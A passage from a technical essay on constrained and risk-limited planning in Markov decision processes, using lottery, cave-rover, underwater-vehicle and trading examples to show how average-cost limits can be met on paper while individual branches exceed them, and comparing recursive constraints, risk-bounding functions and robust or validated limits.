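Chong and colleagues propose that a constraint should cover only the consequences of a decision. At $y$ the policy can no longer affect whether the process enters chain 1, so the limit should apply only to chains 2 and 3. Action $b$ then satisfies the limit, and the same policy is best from both $x$ and $y$. In the lottery example, a separate limit of 0.3 on each of the four possible lives rules out squandering.

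Under this remedy, the overall limit no longer holds. With $b$, the process spends 15% of its time in bad states on average, and no limit covers chain 1. This is acceptable if no policy could have avoided chain 1.

It is less clearly acceptable if an earlier decision at $x$ affects the probability $q$ of entering chain 1. Chong and colleagues maintain that the limit at $y$ should still ignore chain 1, which seems right, because the decision at $y$ comes too late to matter. But the decision at $x$ then needs a limit of its own that includes chain 1, or the policy has no safety reason to avoid it. If the policy will choose $b$ at $y$, a 12.5% limit at $x$ requires

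$$0.2\,q + 0.1\,(1-q) \le 0.125 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \le 0.25 .$$

The policy may therefore choose $b$ if it first reduces the chance of chain 1 to a quarter. A limit set at each decision in this way is a recursive constraint.

### Limits that move with the plan

Another approach keeps the overall limit and makes the plan consistent by treating the current limit as part of the state. In Chow and Pavone (2013), *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, a planner in state $s$ with limit $\ell$ chooses an action $u$ and also a new limit $\ell'(s')$ for every state $s'$ that might come next. It has to satisfy

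$$c(s,u) + \rho\big(\ell'(s')\big) \le \ell ,$$

where $c(s,u)$ is the harm at the current step and $\rho$ is either the ordinary average or a more cautious measure of risk. At every later point, the rest of the plan is optimal for the limit that the planner has brought with it.

Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara (2022), in *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation*, illustrate this mechanism clearly with a limit on expected harm at the end of a process. The optimizer tracks a level that starts at the limit. The level may rise in some branches and fall in others, as long as the average change at each step is zero. On every path, the final harm must not exceed the final level. The limit on average harm thus becomes a limit on each path, which the optimizer chooses.

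In the lottery, this gives the winner little protection. With a 10% chance of winning, the planner can raise the risk limit from 0.3 to 1 after a win and lower it to about 0.22 after a loss. The average is still 0.3 and the plan is time consistent, but the winner is allowed to go broke with certainty.

Chow and Pavone solve this case in their 2015 paper, and their answer seems to contradict that conclusion. In their version, a winner who squanders the money gets an enjoyment of 50 and is certain to go broke, while a winner who saves gets 30 and has a 0.05 chance of going broke. A loser gets 20 with the yacht and 10 without it. They report that the best time-consistent policy is for both to save, with an average enjoyment of 12.

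This is not the optimum of the problem they set. Their constraint also allows the winner to squander, for a higher average:

| Policy | Overall chance of going broke | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Both save | 18.5% | 12 |
| Winner squanders, loser saves | 28% | 14 |
| Winner saves, loser buys the yacht | 36.5% | 21 |
| Winner squanders, loser buys the yacht | 46% | 23 |

The second policy is within the 30% limit and beats the first. Chow and Pavone also update the limit by adding the plan's risk as seen from the new state and subtracting its risk as seen from the old one. For the second policy, the winner's new limit is $0.3 + 1 - 0.28 = 1.02$, which permits squandering, and the loser's is $0.3 + 0.2 - 0.28 = 0.22$. The formulation is sound, but it makes squandering consistent instead of preventing it.

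The optimizer squanders because all four policies in the table are deterministic. If losers can choose at random, they can buy the yacht about 64% of the time while winners save. The overall chance of going broke is then exactly 30%, and average enjoyment rises to 17.75. The yacht adds 10 units of enjoyment for 0.2 of extra risk, or 50 per unit of risk, whereas squandering adds 20 for 0.95, or about 21 per unit. An optimizer that can divide the risk finely therefore gives it to the losers, however rare winning is.

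If squandering were worth more than 77.5 instead of 50, it would yield more per unit of risk than the yacht, and winners would squander even with randomization. Limiting risk to 0.3 separately for winners and for losers would prevent this whatever the rewards were. With the original rewards and randomization allowed, the separate limits would lower average enjoyment only slightly, from 17.75 to about 17.03.

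### Choosing the criterion to fit the plan

Time consistency also depends on how the planner judges its options later. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the basic principle "rather vague" because it leaves open which criterion applies at each stage. Haviv's plan is time consistent if the criterion at $y$ includes the residual limit of 5%, but not if it includes the original limit of 12.5%.

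Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show how much freedom this leaves by starting with a policy and constructing later criteria under which it is time consistent. Their result concerns the measure of risk that a planner minimizes, not a limit on risk, but it relies on the same freedom to choose the later criterion.

The construction compares a rival with the given policy using only outcomes in which the given policy costs no more than the rival at the current step. It measures the risk of the cost difference over those outcomes, then takes the worst result over all rivals. The given policy scores zero because it does not differ from itself, and no rival can score below zero. The construction requires only that, at every step and for every rival, such outcomes have positive probability. Shapiro and Li describe this as the condition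 that no policy is uniformly better.

The condition is weaker than that description suggests, because it compares only the costs of the current step. For example, one policy might cost nothing today but lead to a state where every action costs 100 tomorrow, while another costs 1 today and nothing tomorrow. The first policy meets the condition at both steps, because it has the lower cost today and no action available to it tomorrow would cost less. The constructed criteria then rank it as optimal throughout, although its total cost is 100 and the other policy's is 1.

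Shapiro and Li state that their risk measures depend on the policy they start from. Time consistency is therefore evidence for a plan only if the designer fixed the later criteria before seeing that plan.

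## The cave rover: an optimal plan that exceeds its damage limit in half of its runs

The lottery winner escaped the limit because winning was rare. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a plan exceeds its limit on a branch that comes up half the time.

A rover has to get past a group of caves. One tunnel may be rocky, and driving over rocks does 10 units of damage to the wheels. The designer limits expected damage to 5 units. The rover can't see the rocks directly, so it plans with a belief, the probability it gives to each possible state of the world, which it updates after every observation. It starts by giving rocks a 50% chance.

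The rover first chooses whether to go around the caves or approach them. Going around does 5 units of damage and earns a reward of 10. Approaching does no damage and gives the rover a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. A warning raises the chance of rocks to 80%, so entering the tunnel has an expected damage of 8. An all-clear lowers the chance to 20% and the expected damage to 2. Entering earns 12 in either case.

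The two readings are equally likely. A rover that approaches and then enters whatever the sensor shows therefore has an expected damage of

$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5 ,$$

which is exactly the limit. Because 12 is more than 10, this is the optimal plan. In half of its runs, the rover gets a warning and drives into the tunnel at an expected damage of 8, although it has another option there that would keep it within 5.

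Replanning makes things worse. Approaching the tunnel is a better first move than going around only if the rover will enter even after a warning, and a rover that recalculates after a warning stays out. In 100 simulated runs, a planner that recalculated at every step earned 6.12 on average, compared with the 10 it would have earned by going around. An average of 6.12 is what it would get from a reward of 12 in 51 runs and nothing in the other 49.

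### Why the fault lies in the problem statement

Ho and colleagues call this behavior "stochastic self-destruction". Chance decides which runs exceed the limit, and in those runs the rover accepts avoidable damage beyond it. Ho and colleagues describe the violation as intentional, but maximizing reward under the limit as written is enough to produce it.

They also argue that a better algorithm would not help, because every other plan within the limit earns less, so a perfect solver has to return this one. Banning random choices would not help either, because the plan contains none. The problem is that the limit applies only at the start, so whether the rover may enter after a warning depends on what it would have done after an all-clear, a reading it did not get. If entering after an all-clear did 3 units of damage instead of 2, the average would be 5.5, above the limit, and the rover could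 no longer enter every time it got a warning. Haviv's example also depends on a branch that can no longer happen.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) makes a similar objection to planners that enforce a limit only on average over all future observations. An unlikely observation can reveal that the situation is extremely unsafe but may barely change the average.

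Still, the rover's plan is not obviously bad. Going around also does 5 units of damage, so the plan that looks safer gives up 2 units of reward without reducing the damage to the wheels. As in the drone example, the objection is much stronger if a person may be inside the tunnel, because the plan then makes no use of a warning that could protect them.

### Branches made by a coin toss

In the examples so far, the environment created the branches. A policy can also create branches by choosing at random, as the even division did in the drone example. In the rare branch, it took an act with a 20% risk one time in ten, so its 2% risk there was an average over the random choice. Once the policy has chosen the risky act, the conditional risk is 20%, ten times the limit.

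Optimal policies under an expected-cost constraint often need such a coin. According to Ho and colleagues, they mix a plan that exceeds the limit for more reward with one that stays within it and earns less. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for chance constraints. They require that, from every safe state, the policy stays safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the optimal policy, and let $P(s,a)$ be the probability of staying safe. Under mild continuity conditions, an optimal policy only has to choose two actions and the bias $w$ of a coin:

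$$\max_{a_1,a_2,w}\; w\,Q(s,a_1) + (1-w)\,Q(s,a_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\,P(s,a_1) + (1-w)\,P(s,a_2) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The policy never needs to mix more than two actions, however many are available. Each action can be plotted as a point, with safety on one axis and reward on the other. Mixing actions can reach any point on or inside a string stretched around all of them. The best reward for a given level of safety lies on the string, and each straight piece of string connects two actions. If $\alpha = 0$, the policy doesn't need to randomize, because an average safety of 100% rules out any unsafe action.

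This constraint already applies at every safe state, but it still allows large conditional risks because it is checked before the toss and averages over both outcomes.

The coin increases reward only where each extra bit of permitted risk adds more reward than the one before. In one of Shen and colleagues' simulations, a point must travel past several dangerous regions to a goal, with at most a 17% chance of entering one. The short route runs between the regions and is too risky at that limit, so the best policy without a coin always takes a detour and earns 0.87. The policy with a coin sometimes takes the short route and otherwise takes a more cautious detour, earning 1.83 at the same overall risk. The advantage disappears at a limit of about 22%, where a policy without a coin can take the short route every time.

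Shen and colleagues also tested the idea on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They trained ordinary policies under many different damage limits, then picked the best pair to mix. Mixing raised the reward wherever the curve of reward against the limit bent upwards, and had no effect elsewhere. Their proof for this version averages the results of whole runs, which fits choosing a policy by one coin toss at the start of each run. Their algorithm tosses the coin again at every step, so the proven averages may not hold exactly. The timing of the toss also affects how risk is spread across runs, since a single toss at the start can commit an entire run to the more dangerous policy.

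### A limit carried along each history

Ho and colleagues' remedy is a recursive constraint. A history $h_t$ is the record of all actions and observations before step $t$. Each history has its own limit $d(h_t)$, which starts at the full budget $D$ and falls by the expected cost of every action:

$$d(h_0) = D, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma} .$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief at step $t$ and $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of action $a_t$ under that belief. Dividing by the discount factor $\gamma$ restates what is left in the terms of the next step. At every history the policy can reach, the expected cost $V_C^{\pi}(b_t)$ of the rest of the plan has to satisfy

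$$V_C^{\pi}(b_t) \le d(h_t) .$$

Approaching the tunnel does no damage, so the rover's limit is still 5 after either reading. It may enter after an all-clear, when the expected damage is 2, but not after a warning. Approaching would earn too little if the rover had to turn away half the time, so the best plan is now to go around and earn 10. If the rover had first crossed rough ground with an expected damage of 3, its limit at the tunnel would be 2, just enough to enter after an all-clear.

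The update depends on the action but not on what the rover observes afterwards, so both readings lead to the same limit. This is the main difference from Chow and Pavone's scheme, in which the planner chooses a new limit for each branch and can raise one by lowering another. Here, the 3 units left over after an all-clear can't be moved to the branch with the warning.

The recursive constraint also rules out the coin toss, because the action with a 20% risk would reduce a limit of 0.02 to $0.02 - 0.20 = -0.18$ (with $\gamma = 1$), and no plan can have a negative expected cost. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies the recursive constraint, then some optimal policy makes no random choices. Suppose an optimal policy tosses a coin at some history. Each action the coin might select leads to different later histories, and the policy has to meet the limit in all of them, so each action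 is allowed by itself. At least one of these actions earns as much as their average, so the policy can take that one instead of tossing the coin. Repeating this at every history gives an optimal policy with no random choices.

Bellman's principle also holds again if the planner treats the pair $(b_t, d(h_t))$ as the state. For each pair, the planner picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost, including later costs, is at most $d(h_t)$. Ho and colleagues prove that applying this step to an optimal policy keeps it optimal and within its limits. They also prove that repeating the step leads to a unique best reward, but only if the planner knows at the start which pairs have no acceptable plan. Finding those pairs takes much of the computation.

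The limit falls by the expected damage, regardless of the actual damage. A rover that crosses ground with a 50% chance of rocks uses 5 units of its limit whether or not it hits any. Ho and colleagues present this as a compromise between averaging over all branches and forbidding any violation, which would be too strict for a vehicle that is never sure what lies ahead.

If the rover's sensor is switched off, its belief stays at 50% and the expected damage of entering stays at 5, so the recursive constraint lets it enter every time and earn 12. With the sensor on, entering every time would do the same damage in the same runs, but the constraint forbids it. A rover that could choose whether to use its sensor would earn 2 units more by leaving it off. The constraint therefore protects people only if the designer, not the optimizer, decides what the rover has to observe.

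### How often plans broke the limit, and what the remedy cost

Ho and colleagues compared their recursive planner with several methods for ordinary expected-cost limits on four kinds of problem: the cave example, a larger version with three tunnels, Tiger, and RockSample. In Tiger, an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and each attempt to listen adds 1 unit of cost. In RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks on a grid. The researchers simulated each plan 1,000 times and counted a violation whenever the limit $d(h_t)$ fell below zero during a run. The recursive planner had no violations in any of these problems. The table compares it with one of the standard methods.

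| Problem | Cost limit | Runs with a violation, standard | Reward, standard | Reward, recursive | Average cost, standard | Average cost, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 5 | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 | 5.19 | 5.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 75% | −1.69 | −5.75 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| RockSample, small | 1 | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 1 | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
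| RockSample, large | 1 | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Three tunnels | 1 | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.44 |

The standard plans met the original limit on average, apart from small deviations in the simulations, but broke the carried limit in 36% to 75% of runs. Ho and colleagues conclude that stochastic self-destruction is intrinsic to limits of this kind and not peculiar to one example. With three tunnels, the rover following the standard plan entered the most rewarding one about half the time even when it had observed rocks there. Under the recursive plan, it never entered that tunnel and chose between the other two based on what it observed.

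The recursive constraint mostly redistributed the cost rather than reducing it. It clearly lowered the average cost only in the problem with three tunnels. In the other five problems the average cost barely changed, although the reward fell by about 38% in the small RockSample problem and 39% in the large one.

Some of the lost reward is due to the algorithm. Ho and colleagues repeated most of the tests with a limit of 1,000, too high to affect any plan. In the cave example, the three tunnels and the small RockSample problem, their planner then earned as much as a standard planner with no limit, so the losses of 17%, 36% and 38% in those problems probably come from the constraint itself. In the medium RockSample problem, their planner earned 14.9, while the planner with no limit earned 23.9. It also earned less in Tiger. The algorithm keeps a separate record for every history, so it needs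 more computing resources as problems grow, and it may never finish. On a larger RockSample grid with almost 250,000 states, it found only a plan that drives straight to the exit without touching a rock, as did two of the standard methods.

Replanning was a poor substitute. It reduced violations in most of the problems, but in the small RockSample problem it raised the share of runs with violations from 51% to 78% and cut the reward from 10.43 to 1.68.

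### When one branch can't meet the limit

A recursive rule can also fail to enforce the overall limit. Ganguly and Ghosh show this with a two-step example. Their constraint is a minimum benefit, which becomes a limit on harm if each missing unit of benefit is counted as harm. The process moves to state $A$ or state $B$ with equal probability, and average harm may not exceed 1/2. In $B$, a harm of 1 is unavoidable. In $A$, the policy can cause no harm and earn nothing, or cause a harm of 1/2 and earn 1.

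The limit can be met, but only if the policy does no harm in $A$:

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5 .$$

A planner that works backwards and applies the limit separately in each state sees that a harm of 1/2 is acceptable in $A$, and takes the reward. The average is then

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.75 ,$$

which exceeds the limit by 1/4. The planner has used up in $A$ the room that it needed to make up for $B$.

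Ganguly and Ghosh avoid this by assuming that some policy can meet the threshold on every path. Ho and colleagues' theorems require a similar assumption, that at least one policy satisfies the recursive constraint. Neither assumption holds in this example, because every policy exceeds the limit in $B$. Their formulation would rule out the plan with an average harm of 0.75, but it would also rule out the careful plan, which meets the original limit. A vehicle already on its way must still act, and Ganguly and Ghosh's algorithm takes the least harmful action wherever the limit is out of reach. This changes nothing in $B$, where there is only one action, and it creates no incentive for more caution in $A$.

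The cave rover can ignore a warning because its damage limit applies to the average over branches. Here, averaging also requires caution in $A$, which a rule applied to each branch separately would not.

A designer can instead give different states different limits. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) study policies whose expected future cost, after any history that can occur, must stay within a bound set by the current state. They prove that a policy based only on the current state can get strictly less reward than one that also uses the history, and that even approximating the best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Policies with memory are easier to compute. Gan and Mandal's algorithm runs in polynomial time, comes as close as desired to the best reward, and exceeds each bound by no more than a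 chosen tolerance.

Because these bounds depend only on the current state, they don't tighten after a risky act as Ho and colleagues' limit does. A coin toss can therefore still help, since the bound averages over its outcomes. But state-specific bounds solve Ganguly and Ghosh's example. A bound of 1 in $B$ and 0 in $A$ keeps the average harm at 1/2. To choose these bounds, the designer has to know in advance that harm in $B$ is unavoidable, and has to divide the budget between the branches instead of leaving that to the optimizer.

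## The sampling vehicle: a risk limit that rises with expected reward

A designer may want an optimizer to reserve risk for missions with high expected rewards. Ayton and Williams built Vulcan, their planner for an exploration vehicle, for this purpose. Vulcan uses a risk limit that rises with the plan's expected reward instead of a fixed safety budget.

Ayton and Williams use the example of an underwater vehicle that searches the oceans of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, for valuable samples. Hitting an obstacle ends the mission. A low fixed risk limit keeps the vehicle away from obstacles even if the best samples lie next to them, while a high one lets it pass close to obstacles for samples that are only slightly better. They therefore use a risk bounding function $\Delta$, which gives the highest acceptable probability of failure for each level of expected reward. The function never decreases,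 because mission designers will accept more danger for a much better mission. It is also concave, so each further unit of reward raises the limit by no more than the previous one did. They argue that designers become less willing to add risk when the expected reward is already high.

The limit applies to execution risk, their term for conditional risk. After a history $h$ under a policy $\pi$, it is

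$$er(h,\pi) = \mathbb{P}(\text{failure after } h \mid h, \pi).$$

At the starting state $s_0$, this is the failure probability of the whole mission, and the constraint is

$$er(s_0,\pi) \;\le\; \Delta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{total reward}]\big).$$

### A rich branch that pays for a poor one

The constraint compares two averages over the whole policy. Ayton and Williams point out that an action on one branch can raise the expected reward and so allow more risk on a largely unrelated branch.

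Suppose the limit is 0.1 percentage points per unit of expected reward, up to a maximum of 10%. The vehicle arrives at a rich site or a poor site with equal probability. At the rich site it collects samples worth 100 without danger. At the poor site it can stop, or it can pass through a narrow gap to a sample worth 2 on average, with a 4% chance of a crash.

| Plan | Expected reward | Limit | Probability of failure |
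|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the poor site | 50 | 5.0% | 0% |
| Pass through the gap | 51 | 5.1% | 2% |
| Pass through the gap, if the rich site is worth only 10 | 6 | 0.6% | 2% |

The optimizer sends the vehicle through the gap because 51 is more than 50 and the plan is well within its limit. A mission with an expected reward of 2 would have a limit of 0.2%, a twentieth of the risk the vehicle takes in the gap. The gap becomes acceptable once the rich site is worth 38 or more, even though the gap and the sample behind it are unchanged. In the lottery example, the losers' caution allowed the winner to take more risk. Here the rich site's reward also allows more risk, because it raises the total limit.

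A rising limit does not steer risk towards the branches with the highest rewards either. With the smooth reward functions $R_i(d_i)$ used earlier to derive the shadow price of risk, the condition for the optimum becomes

$$R_i'(d_i) = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda\Delta'} ,$$

where $\Delta'$ is the slope of the function at the plan's expected reward. The right-hand side is the same for every branch. The rising limit makes risk cheaper everywhere, and the optimizer still divides it by a single price.

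Ayton and Williams justify concavity by saying that designers are unlikely to want a much higher probability of failure for a small gain on an already rewarding mission. A concave limit can still allow that trade. Passing through the gap adds 1 to an expected reward of 50 and raises the risk from zero to 2%. The function allows this because it compares total risk with total reward, not the added risk with the added reward. Subtracting a penalty of more than 50 for a lost vehicle would rule it out. Ayton and Williams reject penalties as a substitute for the limit. In their example with three actions, penalties below 125 lead the planner to an action that breaks the limit, and penalties above 125 lead it to one that earns less than the limit would allow. The example doesn't count against using a penalty and a limit together.

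### A test for each history

Because the constraint links all branches, a planner cannot judge one branch without knowing what the policy does in the others. Ayton and Williams replace it with a test that needs only one history at a time. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the action at step $t$ causes an immediate failure, and let $S$ be the product of all the survival probabilities $1-r_t$ along a history. They define the sequence execution risk of a complete history as

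$$ser(h) = \frac{1-S}{S}$$

if the vehicle survives, and as zero if it fails. Dividing by $S$ makes up for the zeros. If a plan consists of one action with a 20% risk, the survivors are 80% of runs and each has a value of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so the average over all runs is 0.2, the true probability of failure. Ayton and Williams prove that this average is always right.

A history passes the test if $ser(h) \le \Delta(f(h))$, where $f(h)$ is the reward credited to it. If every history that the policy can produce passes, and the credited rewards average out to the true expected reward, then

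$$er(s_0,\pi) = \mathbb{E}[ser(h)] \le \mathbb{E}[\Delta(f(h))] \le \Delta(\mathbb{E}[f(h)]) = \Delta(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{total reward}]).$$

The second inequality is Jensen's. The average of a concave function is at most the function's value at the average input, so concavity also makes the method work.

If a fixed limit $D$ replaces $\Delta$, the test requires $1-S \le D/(1+D)$ along every history, so no branch can use risk that another leaves unused, much as under Ho and colleagues' recursive constraint. With a rising limit, whether a branch can do so depends on how the planner credits rewards.

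If $f(h)$ is the reward the vehicle actually earns on that history, a high reward at the rich site can no longer offset a low one at the poor site. A vehicle that survives the gap has a sequence execution risk of about 4.2% and a reward of about 2.1, which allows a risk of only 0.2%. But this version is often too strict. An action that nearly always earns a high reward may have one unlikely outcome that earns nothing, and a single history that exceeds its risk limit is enough to exclude the action. Ayton and Williams therefore credit each action with its average reward over all its possible outcomes.

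Reward from the good site can then still raise the risk limit at the poor one. Suppose the model gives the vehicle's first action two possible outcomes, samples worth 100 or nothing. Every history gets a credit of 50 for that action, including those that continue at the poor site. Adding the 2 for the last sample brings the limit there to 5.2%, so the vehicle may pass through the gap. If the model instead has the vehicle first find out which site it has reached and then collect the samples in a separate step, the poor history gets a credit of only 2 and the gap is ruled out. The mission is the same in both cases, so a designer who relies on the local test has to check how the model divides the mission into steps.

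Reward from earlier in the same history can also allow more risk later. In one outcome that Ayton and Williams show, the vehicle has already taken good samples, so it takes the risk of passing between two obstacles, where it finds little. This makes sense if it has already transmitted its data, but if a crash would destroy what it has collected, its success so far is a reason for more caution.

### Speed and lost reward

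Every policy that passes the test meets the overall limit, but some that fail it can meet the limit too, so the planner may exclude the best policy. Ayton and Williams measured the resulting loss on a gambling game with three machines. Each play carries a failure risk of 0.05% to 0.15%, a failure ends the game, and the player learns how well each machine pays by using it. With a limit of 0.2 percentage points per unit of expected reward, the loss was zero for two plays and between 2.2% and 3.3% for three to eight plays. When they varied the slope of the limit, the loss averaged 4.45% across the settings that had any.

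In exchange, the planner can work backwards as if there were no constraint and look at each history only once. With six plays, this was about 600 times faster than an exact method that also considers every history separately. The full version of Vulcan saves more time by sampling histories, mostly the promising ones. In a game of ten plays with a fixed limit of 1.25%, it always had a complete policy after 310 seconds, with an average loss of 1.2%. An exact search guided by rules of thumb took 3,516 seconds, but was faster than Vulcan on games of up to seven plays.

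The underwater vehicle simulation had nine moves, with eight directions and four possible readings each, which gives about $3.5\times10^{13}$ histories. The risk limit was about 0.9% at an expected reward of 2 and 2.5% at 10. Vulcan returned a policy after three minutes. The vehicle goes between the obstacles in some outcomes, but turns away in others because of low readings just before the gap.

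If the search stops early, the guarantee covers only the explored part of the policy. In the ten-play game, Vulcan's estimate of its policy's expected reward sometimes fell as the search continued, because the search kept finding histories that failed the test.

### When the planner's estimates set the limit

The guarantee also assumes that the model is right about rewards and risks. With a fixed limit, an error about reward can only lead to a poor plan, but with a rising limit it can also loosen the limit, because the optimizer's own forecast of reward determines how much risk it may take. Searching for the best plan makes such errors more likely to matter, even if the estimates are right on average.

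Suppose five routes each have a true failure probability of 4%, and the limit is 3%. For each route, the planner's estimate is 2% or 6% with equal probability, independently of the others, so every estimate is correct on average. No route meets the limit, but the chance that at least one appears to is $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%. The lowest of the five estimates averages

$$\tfrac{31}{32}\times 2\% + \tfrac{1}{32}\times 6\% \approx 2.1\% ,$$

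while the route it belongs to still has a risk of 4%. In general, if the estimates $\hat q_i$ average out to the true risks $q_i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat q_i\big] \le \min_i q_i ,$$

and adding equally good candidates widens the gap. This is the optimizer's curse, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to work by Smith and Winkler in 2006. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), groups of six or seven bidders lost money in auctions where groups of three or four still made some profit.

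With a rising limit, the same thing can happen even when the planner's risk estimates are exact. Suppose each of the five routes is worth 30 and has a 4% risk. At 0.1 percentage points per unit of reward, the limit is 3% and no route is acceptable. If the planner estimates each reward as 20 or 40 with equal probability, at least one route will again appear acceptable 97% of the time, because an estimate of 40 raises the limit to 4%. The same overestimate also makes the planner rank that route above any it estimates at 20.

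This can happen without anyone understating a risk on purpose. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the effect in programs that learn both their behavior and their estimates of harm. When such a program exceeds its limit, it looks for actions with low estimated harm, so it tends to pick those whose harm it has underestimated. They compared two standard algorithms' estimates with the average harm over 1,000 runs and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training, which made dangerous actions with high rewards look safe.

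### How far optimized plans exceed their limits

Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, measured the excess for a planner supplying 30 distribution centers with uncertain demand. The planner used 1,000 past demand records to choose the cheapest plan whose failure rate on those records was within the limit. They calculated how often the plan would fail on new demand and averaged the results over 32 repetitions. In one version, a single limit covered all the centers and demand was light-tailed, so extreme values were very rare. In the other, each center had its own limit and demand was heavy-tailed.

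| Limit on failure | Actual rate, one limit, light tails | Actual rate, separate limits, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.7% | 22.8% |
| 10% | 15.7% | 12.2% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |

The stricter the limit, the more times larger the true failure rate was, reaching 32 times the limit at 0.1%. This happened because the optimizer searched a vast number of plans for one that fitted the particular 1,000 records in the sample. Bad luck with the sample cannot explain the excess by itself. Under the 0.1% limit, a plan could fail on at most one record, and a plan chosen in advance with a true failure rate of 3.2% would have less than one chance in a trillion of doing so well.

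Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues ran a similar test in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026), using knapsack problems. In these, the planner picks the most valuable set of items whose uncertain weights must stay within several capacities. The planner again optimized over 1,000 sampled scenarios, and they checked each plan on a million new ones. With a 10% risk limit, 75% of the plans for small problems met the limit, but only 25% of the plans for large problems did. With a 1% limit, none of the 40 plans for medium and large problems met it. A narrow miss counts as a failure in these figures, so they show how often plans exceed the limit but not by how much.

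### Margins, fresh tests and robust limits

The simplest reply is a safety margin. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes training several estimators of harm and using their average plus a multiple of their spread. This helps where the estimators disagree, but an error they all share adds nothing to the spread. Gao and colleagues instead add a penalty to situations that resemble ones in which the program has already done harm, which considerably reduced violations at a similar level of reward. Margins can also make plans less valuable. In Dumouchelle and colleagues' tests, a method that splits the limit equally among the constraints and assumes normally distributed errors met the limit every time, but its plans were worth 1.6% to 7.5% less than the best known.

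Another reply is to test the chosen plan on data that played no part in choosing it. In the example with five routes, a second independent estimate of the chosen route's risk would average 4%, because the optimizer did not select it for being low. Dumouchelle and colleagues generate $N$ candidate plans first and then choose among them using $V$ new scenarios. Choosing on the new scenarios brings back some of the curse, but only over $N$ plans instead of every possible one. To make up for it, they tighten the limit by

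$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2V}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates, a million scenarios and $\delta = 5\%$, the margin is only 0.22 percentage points. This version met the limit in every problem, and its plans were on average at most 0.64% worse than the best known in any setting. With only 1,000 scenarios, the margin would be 3.9 points even for a single plan, too much for a 1% limit.

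A simulator can easily generate a million scenarios, but they inherit its errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard method, which predicts outcomes with a model and then optimizes the assignment, still produced an estimated gain of about 60%. Choosing the policy with half the data and judging it with a second model trained on the other half does not reliably solve the problem, because both models can have the same biases. The policy has to be tested on real outcomes. For a vehicle, that could mean 299 missions without a loss before a designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

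A robust constraint requires the limit to hold for every model that is reasonably consistent with the data. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* applies this to step-by-step decisions. The method puts a confidence set around the estimated effects of each action and calculates the highest failure probability those sets allow. If the sets contain the true effects, this bound holds for every policy at once, including one that the optimizer picks after seeing the data. In a test with 256 possible policies, the method returned no policy with 1,000 samples per action, returned one in 30 of 150 trials with 2,000, and always returned one with 5,000 or more. Every policy it returned met the limit under the true model.

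The added cost depends heavily on which models the designer includes. Deo and Murthy calculated it for a plan that accounts for every distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimated one. With light-tailed demand, this robust plan cost 33% more than the ordinary one at a 5% limit and 120% more at a 0.8% limit. With heavy tails, the increases were 235% and 9,067%. When demand is light-tailed, using the chi-squared divergence instead raises the cost only by a constant factor as the limit gets stricter. The Wasserstein distance, another common choice, makes the robust plan exponentially more expensive.

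If the risk limit rises with expected reward, the planner must guard against overestimating reward as well as underestimating risk. It can still rank plans by its ordinary estimates, but it should calculate each plan's limit from a low estimate of the reward. In the example where each route was worth 30, estimates could be wrong by up to 10 in either direction. Subtracting 10 from each estimate gives at most 30, so no limit exceeds 3% and the planner rejects all five routes.

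## The trader under a loss-probability limit who leaves the worst outcomes uninsured

A chance constraint limits the probability of a failure regardless of its size. This matters little when every failure wrecks the same vehicle, but financial losses vary in size. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, showed that a trader under such a limit may let the largest losses grow.

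Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will exceed, over a given period, only with some small stated probability. If a fund's one-year VaR at 1% is \$10 million, it has a 1% chance of losing more than \$10 million in a year. A cap on VaR is a chance constraint on wealth. With $W$ for the trader's final wealth, $F$ for a floor and $\alpha$ for the safety budget, it requires

$$\mathbb{P}(W < F) \le \alpha .$$

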